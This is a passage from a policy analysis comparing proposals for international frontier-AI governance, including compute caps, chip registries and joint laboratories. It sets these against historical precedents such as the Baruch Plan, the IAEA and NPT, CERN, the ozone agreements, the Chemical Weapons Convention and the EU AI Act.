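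China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the US, ITPro reports in *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Broad access is very different from keeping the best models in a few guarded data centres.

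American leadership looks doubtful as well. Brundage had hoped that President Trump's liking for deals might help. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate, although he agreed to talks with China that month. Without China, the project would be one side in a race, and its members could slow down only while their lead lasted.

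### Has Hassabis given up on a CERN for AI?

Demis Hassabis's case is a good test of whether a merger is feasible, because he has wanted a joint effort for years and, until 5 August 2026, ran one of the companies that would have to take part. He then stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

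In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit, he told The Guardian that international oversight could begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments (Milmo, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, 2023). He wanted this to be followed by "a Cern for AI safety", which would be a research centre rather than a merger, and perhaps one day by an equivalent of the IAEA to audit companies (OODA Loop, *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*).

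When Hassabis gave his conditional yes to a pause at Davos in January 2026, he described something closer to Brundage's project. The best minds would take "the final steps" to artificial general intelligence together, with help from philosophers and social scientists (*Hassabis on the future of AI*). But he added that it would be no use for one company, or even the whole West, to pause unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards, and he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". He had made a similar complaint after the Paris summit a year earlier, when he compared AI with the world's poor record on climate (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). Robert Wright, whose newsletter reported the Davos exchange, noted that such a conditional promise is easy to make because nobody expects the condition to be met soon.

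Since then Hassabis has pursued more modest plans. At the G7 summit in June 2026, he and Amodei proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules, but no binding commitments followed, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). In a July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the US to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight.

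Companies would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary. That could give them some of the breathing room Brundage wants without making them merge.

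The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, TechCentral reports. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release, according to Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

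Others were less enthusiastic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had just accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and Senator Bernie Sanders demanded binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

The companies' version is weaker than the one Hassabis proposed. The companies now plan to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by early 2027 without government oversight, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The reports don't specify any enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the body could probably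 do little about a company that refused to take part or ignored a failed test.

Hassabis hasn't publicly abandoned the joint project. He doesn't mention CERN in his July essay, but he ends it by calling for a shared global framework and for the best minds to work together, much as he did at Davos. In 2023 he put the research centre before the auditing agency, but in 2026 he put testing first. He also told other company leaders that the standards body might eventually play an international role like the IAEA's, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). His essay gives no date or conditions for a joint laboratory. Since he thinks artificial general intelligence is probably only a few years away, and wanted the joint effort for the final steps towards it, putting it off much longer could amount to giving it up.

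His record supports Segerie's view that a merger is politically unlikely, since a sympathetic head of a leading company chose to campaign for something else. But he spent months building support for mandatory tests and a possible slowdown, so his record doesn't suggest that hoping for a CERN for AI distracted him from limits. If the standards body works, the companies will at least have some practice in trusting one another.

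## Treaty designs that combine or separate limits and a joint project

A treaty on frontier AI can include a joint laboratory from the start, allow one to be added later, or omit one. The choice affects who enforces the treaty's limits and what countries get for accepting them.

Belfield proposes four institutions that governments could build up gradually. National regulators would supervise large training runs, and an International AI Agency would harmonise their rules and check compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing large numbers of advanced chips. A public-private partnership would bring together the United States, its allies and the leading companies to train frontier models.

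In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose that one institution both enforce limits and do joint research. They recommend a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to develop an AI system. A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would enforce the cap, study how to control very powerful AI and prepare for emergencies.

The third design has no joint laboratory. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think companies will probably build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

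### What governments would forbid

All three designs measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training. Limiting dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

Belfield sets his threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which he described in 2024 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A company planning a larger run would first notify its government. In time it would also have to make a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, and it might need permission to start. Regulators could hold back the finished model if tests didn't show it was safe enough. But no run would be illegal just because of its size.

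*Taking control* recommends a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny. Companies somewhat below the cap would still have to show affirmative evidence of safety. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fifth of his threshold but 20 times the cap in *Taking control*.

Scher and colleagues choose the same ceiling and add several lower limits:

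- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

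These numbers are consistent with each other. At half their peak speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. A small undeclared cluster is therefore a tolerable risk, while a large data centre needs constant monitoring.

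People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the ceiling by mid-2025. No one could recall downloadable models, but the treaty would aim to stop people from substantially improving them.

A fixed ceiling on training compute becomes less protective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years.

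Belfield intends his threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. This would keep the burden on smaller developers low, but increasingly capable models would escape the extra scrutiny. He accepts that large algorithmic advances, or better ways of training across scattered machines, would make his whole design much less attractive.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because without these restrictions, a limit on computing power meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by two-thirds every year until it reached the level of consumer computers. If their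 estimate is right, a treaty that limits only computing power would give governments a few years, and they would have to decide in advance how to use them.

### Who would check

In Belfield's design, national regulators would first review companies' plans and test results, and auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. The international agency would begin by comparing companies' promises with independent findings. Later it might monitor data centres remotely and send inspectors to look for tampering.

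To keep track of the chips, governments would give each one a unique number and record its transfers in a registry. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry. To check a chip's location, an official would send it a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. The signal has to travel there and back and can't go faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres.

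Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every chip. If a share f of the registered chips were missing, checking n randomly chosen chips would reveal at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a tenth of the chips missing, 50 checks would find a missing one 99.5 per cent of the time, but with one in a thousand missing, they would do so only about 5 per cent of the time. Random checks may be good enough for frontier AI, because a thief would need a great many chips to compete.

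*Taking control* proposes that MAGIC enforce the cap, while national audits cover companies below it. Putting inspectors and researchers in one institution could help the inspectors keep up with the science. But if MAGIC also built powerful systems, it would be policing its own laboratory. Belfield's agency would also have two roles, promoting AI and policing it, much as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. But he leaves frontier training to a separate partnership, which the agency could inspect from outside. This division is safer, because inspectors who depend on a laboratory's success have a reason to overlook its faults.

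The checks in Scher and colleagues' treaty are the most intrusive. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory onwards and watch how their owners used them. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval. To enforce the research ban, officials would interview scientists, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

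The weakest part is how the draft handles surprise inspections. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would also gather its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned, which would help. But the draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities that they credibly believe are being used to build superintelligence. A blocked inspection could leave a suspicious government choosing between doing nothing and escalating, so the country under suspicion should not have a veto.

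### Chips in exchange for rules

Belfield's proposal would encourage countries to join mainly by making access to advanced chips depend on certification. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps in making these chips, so an agreement among these five governments could cover almost the whole supply. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country that failed certification for long, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The country could regain access by bringing its rules into line.

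The supplier countries would have their own reason to enforce this. Once they had regulated their own companies, they wouldn't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercut them by allowing unsafe training. The restriction would also affect very few ordinary buyers, since Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would offer members much the same deal without a joint laboratory. It would normally allow chip sales to members and prohibit sales to everyone else, and members could keep running existing AI systems under supervision.

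The strongest objection to Belfield's design is that it offers China very little. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage and theft. He also expects the inspection agency to consist of US allies. The partnership could reassure China by sharing information about its training runs, allowing inspections and showing that it had no secret clusters. Belfield suggests that a later arms-control agreement might build on these measures.

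He answers that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least let China regain access if it could prove that it met the safety rules. That would be better than a permanent ban. But the agency that certified compliance would probably not include China, and Belfield expects the partnership to prolong China's exclusion from the frontier. A Chinese government would have good reason to doubt that certification would ever give it access to the best chips.

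Belfield also argues that a project with allies would look less threatening than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade so many participants to join a secret attack. Yet he expects the US government to make the main decisions and keep the computing clusters on its own soil. Allies could object or leave, which might slow down a reckless American president, but China couldn't rely on that restraint.

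### Who could still build frontier AI

Under Belfield's first three institutions, companies could keep building frontier models if they followed the rules. The partnership would then gradually take over this work. It would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and expand only if the pilot went well. Members could use the model remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could run their own copies.

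He bases this more on the Joint Strike Fighter, the US-led programme that developed the F-35 aircraft, than on CERN. In that programme, allies share the cost while the United States leads and gets first access. (He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.)

Brundage hopes companies will join a merged project through a series of small, matching commitments. Belfield would put more pressure on them. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. Private companies could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. They would still be legally free to train a frontier model, but might be unable to get the chips they needed.

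This creates a conflict between the last two institutions. The Secure Chips Agreement promises advanced chips to countries that adopt certified rules, but exclusive sales to the partnership would leave compliant countries outside it with older chips. Belfield argues that developers can't compete at the frontier without a steady supply of new chips. A country that had accepted inspections in the hope of running its own frontier programme would therefore lose that chance. Governments could avoid this by reserving a share of new chips for compliant countries outside the partnership, but several frontier projects would then continue.

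One of Belfield's reasons for the partnership has also weakened. He expected frontier AI to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the largest companies might afford, and perhaps eventually more than any company could afford. But the largest US technology companies already plan to invest on that scale without governments sharing the cost, so the case for a merger now depends more on safety and legitimacy.

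*Taking control* is less clear about who could build frontier AI. Its recommendation for the cap mentions no exception for MAGIC, whose listed tasks include research on control but not training larger models. However, the paper refers to an earlier proposal for MAGIC by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis. Scher and colleagues cite that proposal, along with Brundage's plan, as an example of a joint project to develop AI. If MAGIC could exceed the cap, it would be a merged frontier project with a legal monopoly. If not, it would be a safety research centre that also had the power to enforce limits. Governments would need to settle this before signing, because a country might accept the research centre but refuse the monopoly.

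Scher and colleagues' treaty doesn't set up a joint project to build more capable AI. The technical body could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations, but the United States or China could veto each exception. The technical body would also lead a modest joint research effort on better ways to monitor chips, and inspectors would need the results.

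They reject the idea that pooling development would make superintelligence safe. They argue that nobody knows how to align such a system, so an international body might remove the pressure to race but would still face the same unsolved technical problem. This is a good argument against a merged project that plans to build superintelligence quickly, but a weaker one against a project that spends its first years on safety and has the authority to wait.

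### Whether the laboratory comes with the limits or after them

Belfield's plan puts limits first, starting with national regulation and existing export controls, which governments could extend into the agency and the chip agreement. Membership of the chip agreement might be a condition for joining the allied partnership. He compares the partnership with private and national projects on seven qualities and ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The other three institutions could work without the partnership, so the limits would remain if it failed.

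*Taking control* combines the laboratory and the prohibition by having the same institution do the research and enforce the cap. The most serious practical objection is that governments are unlikely to agree on a global cap immediately. *Taking control* answers that they should "at a minimum" build the infrastructure and institutions needed to introduce one later.

That answer is reasonable, but it could reverse the intended order, with MAGIC's researchers working for years before its inspectors had anything to enforce. Governments could then cite the laboratory as evidence that they were acting, which is the outcome Segerie fears. To prevent this, governments could start with the parts of the institution that prepare for a cap, such as a chip registry and trained inspectors, and fund the laboratory only once a date for the cap was set in law.

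Scher and colleagues would put any joint development last. They want the halt to continue until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible criteria for ending it include years of successful alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". A joint project would then be one of the safeguards that allowed the limits to be lifted.

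Joint research could start much earlier. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins with US–China declarations and research on verification. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, notify each other of large training runs and invest in international safety research. They would build shared research infrastructure while negotiating the limits. The path also includes a scheme for pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without running fully independent programmes. So even the strictest of the three designs allows a modest joint effort before the prohibition, though not one that advances the frontier.

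The hardest objection to this treaty is that neither the American nor the Chinese government would sign it. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to sign. They reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that leaders would find the will to act if they understood the danger. Their reply gives little reason to expect that leaders will change their minds, though it explains why they might.

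The staged path is a better answer, because the early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which resembles one of the early steps. But a government gives up almost nothing by setting up such a channel, and closing down frontier training would be a much larger step.

| | Belfield | *Taking control* | Scher and colleagues |
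|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Frontier runs that break national rules, with extra scrutiny from 10²⁶ FLOP | Development above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that advances general AI capabilities |
| Who checks? | National regulators, then an international agency | MAGIC, with national audits below the cap | A technical body, plus US and Chinese intelligence |
| Who may still build frontier AI? | Approved companies, then mainly the allied partnership | No company, and unclear for MAGIC | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions for specific uses |
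| What happens first? | National rules and chip controls | The cap and MAGIC together, or the institutions first if a cap must wait | Transparency and research on verification, then the halt |
| Does a joint project support the limits? | Optional: it could concentrate training where inspectors can see it | Essential as designed, because MAGIC enforces the cap | Joint research supports verification, while joint development is only a possible condition for ending the halt |

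## Which came first in past agreements

The three treaty designs put limits and joint work in different orders, and past agreements may show which order works. Segerie's memo, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, claims that setting limits first and building an institution second "mirrors how international governance actually works". The dates of his three examples, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ozone agreements and the EU's AI Act, only partly support this claim.

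Which came first often depends on which step counts as agreeing to a limit. Negotiators settle a text, then governments sign and ratify it, and it binds them only when it enters into force, which may be years later.

| Case | Key dates | What came first? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks on atomic energy | US plan and Soviet reply, June 1946; impasse, May 1948 | Nothing, because the two sides never agreed on an order | Two years without a result |
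| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Agency, July 1957; treaty in force, March 1970 | The institution | 12 years 7 months between them |
| CERN | Proposal, December 1949; convention in force, September 1954 | The institution, with no limits on anyone else planned | 4 years 9 months |
| Ozone layer | Vienna Convention, March 1985; Montreal Protocol, September 1987; fund agreed, June 1990 | Cooperation on research, then limits, then the fund | 2 years 6 months from convention to protocol |
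| Chemical weapons | Convention signed, January 1993; in force with an inspectorate, April 1997 | The agreed text, but the ban and the inspectorate took effect together | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act | Political deal, December 2023; decision creating the AI Office, January 2024; Act in force, August 2024 | The political deal, then the Office, then the law | 47 days, then about six months |

### A quarrel over order, 1946–1948

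In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to abolish atomic weapons and keep nuclear energy peaceful. The United States was the only country with the bomb and had about half a dozen in mid-1946, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* by Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser.

The American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They concluded that inspectors could not guarantee safety if every country ran its own nuclear industry, so they proposed an international authority that would own all mined uranium, run every plant that could easily make bomb material and license the rest. In today's terms, the plan combined a merged project that had a legal monopoly with a ban on weapons.

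The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add guaranteed punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its ratification. They would discuss international controls only afterward, and until then each country would be responsible for punishing its own violators.

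Each country's plan put the early risk on the other. Baruch's plan had the authority begin with a worldwide survey of uranium, so foreign staff would enter the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up a single bomb. The Soviet government relied on the secrecy of its factories and military sites to protect it from an American atomic attack. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb. The Americans were also sending soldiers home from Europe and counted on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army.

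The dispute over the veto made this worse. Most UN members sided with the United States, and the Soviet Union had joined the UN partly because the veto protected it from being outvoted. Baruch was asking it to give up that protection on atomic weapons, where it was weakest.

Baruch forced a vote on 30 December 1946 and won it 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote was not enough to put the plan into effect, because the commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still use its veto.

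In June 1947 the Soviets offered much more, proposing an international commission that would inspect mines and nuclear plants periodically and conduct special investigations of suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote to a colleague in Paris that the chance of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But the Soviets still insisted that the ban be in force before governments set up the inspections. The Western majority rejected the offer in April 1948, and the UN commission reported an impasse the following month, after more than 200 meetings.

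Goldschmidt helped write the statement of rejection, which called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any country to renounce atomic weapons without an assurance that nobody else could make them. He noted with some irony that by 1986, 127 countries had done that by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those countries had no bombs to give up, and an ally's nuclear weapons protected some of them.

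The order of steps was not the only cause of the failure. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved wording on international inspection in November 1946. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In the summer of 1946, Congress barred American officials by law from sharing nuclear know-how, even for industry, until effective safeguards existed. A better timetable would probably not have produced disarmament, but Goldschmidt thought that serious talks on the 1947 offer might have kept the two arsenals small.

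Governments could have avoided part of the quarrel by trading concessions step by step, for example access to some Soviet mines for some American bombs. Baruch's plan had stages, but the Americans would have handed over their weapons only in the last one.

### The agency that waited for its treaty

President Eisenhower tried to bypass the dispute with a joint project. On 8 December 1953 he proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium and other bomb material to a new agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. He said one advantage was that they could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system. He hoped the donations would gradually shrink both arsenals. The IAEA's *History* records that 81 countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956. It took effect on 29 July 1957.

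The central idea failed almost at once. Fischer writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Fischer, who had helped negotiate the statute, called the scheme a "technical fix" that could not work until the two powers had decided to reduce their arsenals. This supports Segerie's belief that political will matters most, but the case doesn't fit the order he infers from that belief.

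Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that when the new agency opened, none of its four intended tasks was likely to start soon, and that for several years it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". It spent much of its time helping poorer countries use radioactive materials in medicine and farming.

Inspection developed slowly and against opposition. In 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency postpone setting up a safeguards division, but lost by 17 votes to 6. A Japanese research reactor became the first plant under agency safeguards in 1959. The governing board adopted general rules for small reactors in January 1961, and inspectors made their first visit, to a research reactor in Norway, in 1962. The rules then required inspectors to give at least a week's notice and allowed the host government to reject any inspector.

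Governments could also bypass the IAEA. In 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom, the European Communities' nuclear body, would check how its own members used American nuclear material. This kept IAEA inspectors out of most of western Europe until 1978.

The treaty began later and separately. Ireland first proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, more than a year after the agency opened, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The United States and the Soviet Union came to share that aim after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2016).

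So the institution came more than 12 years before the limit, the reverse of the order Segerie sees in this case. He could fairly reply that the inspections people now associate with the IAEA came after the treaty. The agency's earlier rules mostly covered single plants or shipments of fuel. The treaty obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material, and the agency wrote the detailed rules for those checks in 1971. Segerie's order is right only if "institution" means an inspectorate with a broad legal mandate, rather than the organisation itself.

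Starting early had some value, because the treaty's drafters could give the job to trained inspectors who already had working procedures. But it didn't slow the arms race in the years before the treaty. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 between 1952 and 1960, and the Soviet arsenal grew from 50 to 1,700. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

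### CERN had nobody to restrain

CERN's founding overlapped with these events but involved a much easier bargain. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in a statement to a conference in Lausanne. The following June the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO to support regional laboratories. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in February 1952 and chose Geneva as the site that autumn. Twelve countries signed the convention in 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954.

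The physicists did most of the persuading. Seifert, whose account is openly partisan, gives much of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian who had avoided fission research during the war and turned down a chair in Chicago because of the secrecy there. Amaldi toured Europe with Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of science, to win over governments and academics. British officials wondered whether they could spend the money better elsewhere, and critics now ask a similar question about a CERN for AI.

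Four things made agreement possible:

- The laboratory would publish its results, so no member had to fear that another would keep a discovery to itself.
- No company sold particle physics, so the laboratory threatened nobody's business.
- The convention ruled out military work, and the laboratory had no nuclear reactors that could produce bomb material.
- Nobody outside had to stop doing anything.

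Few of these conditions hold for AI. A safety research centre comes closest to meeting them, since it wouldn't need to restrain anyone. But some of its results, such as ways to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon, would be too dangerous to publish. A catch-up laboratory would compete with private companies, and its models would have military uses whatever its charter allowed. A merged frontier project would meet none of the four conditions.

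CERN's council decided in late 2023 to let cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). CERN had not excluded a country's scientists on its own initiative before, even during the Cold War. If a war can divide physicists who do no weapons work, members of a joint AI laboratory should expect pressure to exclude each other much sooner.

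Seifert suggests that CERN also worked as a quiet form of arms control. In his account, the United States backed it partly to tie West Germany into Europe and to draw European physicists towards research without military use, which may have delayed the French bomb by two to ten years. He offers no direct evidence for the delay. The idea still deserves attention because it would make a joint project an alternative to a limit, while most current proposals treat such a project as a reward for a limit or a rival to one.

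CERN therefore can't settle whether limits or laboratories should come first. Its founders weren't trying to limit anything outside their own laboratory.

### Limits on chemicals that harm the ozone layer

The ozone agreements are Segerie's best example of tightening a weak agreement over time, but they didn't begin with a red line. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1977, the UN's environment programme set up a committee to coordinate research, and the next year the United States banned most CFC sprays. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and monitoring but didn't require them to cut CFC production.

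British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica two months later. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the production and use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. This supports Segerie, because governments agreed on numerical limits before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. However, they did have a decade of shared research to draw on.

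The protocol entered into force in January 1989. In June 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and create a fund to help poorer countries comply. Two years later they moved the deadline for richer countries up to 1996.

Two features of the protocol made this possible. A two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. The talks on autonomous weapons have no such rule. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which gave them a reason to join.

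Substitutes mattered just as much. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as limits came closer. The prospect of a rule led the company to do the research that made the rule cheap to obey. (Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to add them to the protocol in 2016.)

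Frontier AI has no comparable substitute yet. A company that stops training larger models can still sell its existing ones or build narrower systems for particular tasks, but customers wouldn't regard these as the same product. A firm limit might encourage companies to look for safer designs, as it did with CFCs. If companies didn't because the research was too uncertain to be profitable, governments would have a reason to fund it.

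### A ban and its inspectors in one treaty

In 1925, governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but they set up no inspectorate and left countries free to make and store them. Iraq had joined the agreement but still used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s.

Diplomats in Geneva began working towards a full ban on chemical weapons in 1980 and finished the text 12 years later. During the talks, several governments ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants to find out what inspectors could check without learning trade secrets. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, so they had accepted much of what the treaty would require before it was finished.

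The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It required members to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors from a new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A preparatory commission spent the next four years hiring and training staff and writing procedures. The ban took effect and the organisation came into existence on 29 April 1997, and inspections began within weeks.

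The inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks by July 2023. The treaty has not stopped every violation, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. But its drafters solved a problem that Baruch and Gromyko had failed to solve, by starting the prohibition and the inspections together. No member had to disarm on trust or open its factories before others accepted the same duty.

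The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful precedent for an AI treaty that requires verification. Governments began testing inspection methods before diplomats had finished the text, which shows how much preparation such a treaty needs. The comparison is limited because an army with other weapons can give up poison gas far more easily than a modern economy can give up advanced AI.

### Forty-seven days in Brussels

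The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on 8 December 2023. On 24 January 2024, the Commission decided to create the AI Office. Parliament and the member states gave final approval to the Act that spring, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Segerie writes that the AI Office was established after the Act had passed. That is true if "passed" refers to the political deal, but the decision creating the Office came before the final votes and about six months before the Act became law. The Commission could then prepare for enforcement while legislators finished the formalities, much as the preparatory commission did for the chemical weapons treaty.

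His point about technical detail is sound. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it leaves much of the rest to codes and standards. Negotiators could agree on a rough measure without knowing exactly what makes a model dangerous.

The speed with which the AI Office was set up is a poor guide to what an international agency could do. The Commission already had lawyers, a budget, office space and authority over the EU's internal market, so it could build the office out of an existing department, and no government had to ratify anything. The binding duties also came later than the office. The Act's first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Governments have since postponed some of the Act's other duties.

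### How far the cases support a rule

Segerie's three examples fit his order to different degrees. The AI Act fits if one counts from the political deal. The ozone agreements fit if a promise to cooperate on research counts as the first step, although that promise contained no red line. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits only if one ignores the first 12 years of the IAEA.

Even three perfect matches would prove little. If either order were equally likely, all three cases would start with limits one time in eight. Segerie also didn't choose his examples at random. People remember treaties that worked, and someone making a different argument could pick CERN and the early IAEA.

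His list omits an important case, the Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Governments agreed on the ban first and meant to strengthen verification later. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectorate. With chemical weapons, 72 years passed between the ban on use and the first inspectors. These cases show that when governments agree on a limit first, the institution can be delayed for decades.

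Building the institution first carries the opposite risk, that it may have no treaty to enforce. The IAEA eventually got one, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union became frightened enough to cooperate.

Politics also tends to determine the order, so it is hard to say how much the order itself contributed. Governments that already want a ban will write inspections into it, and others may settle for a laboratory or a research convention. The Cuban missile crisis, the ozone hole and the end of the Cold War probably did more for the agreements that followed than the order did. Comparisons between AI and nuclear energy need particular caution because the two technologies are "very different", as *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out.

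These cases are enough to reject the claim that limits normally come before institutions, but they don't show that institutions normally come first. They are more informative about speed. The International Atomic Energy Agency took three years and eight months from Eisenhower's speech to its legal start, CERN took almost five years, and the Montreal Protocol became binding nearly four years after the Vienna Convention. The chemical weapons treaty took 12 years to negotiate and more than four years after signature to take effect. Only the EU acted within months, using powers it already had.

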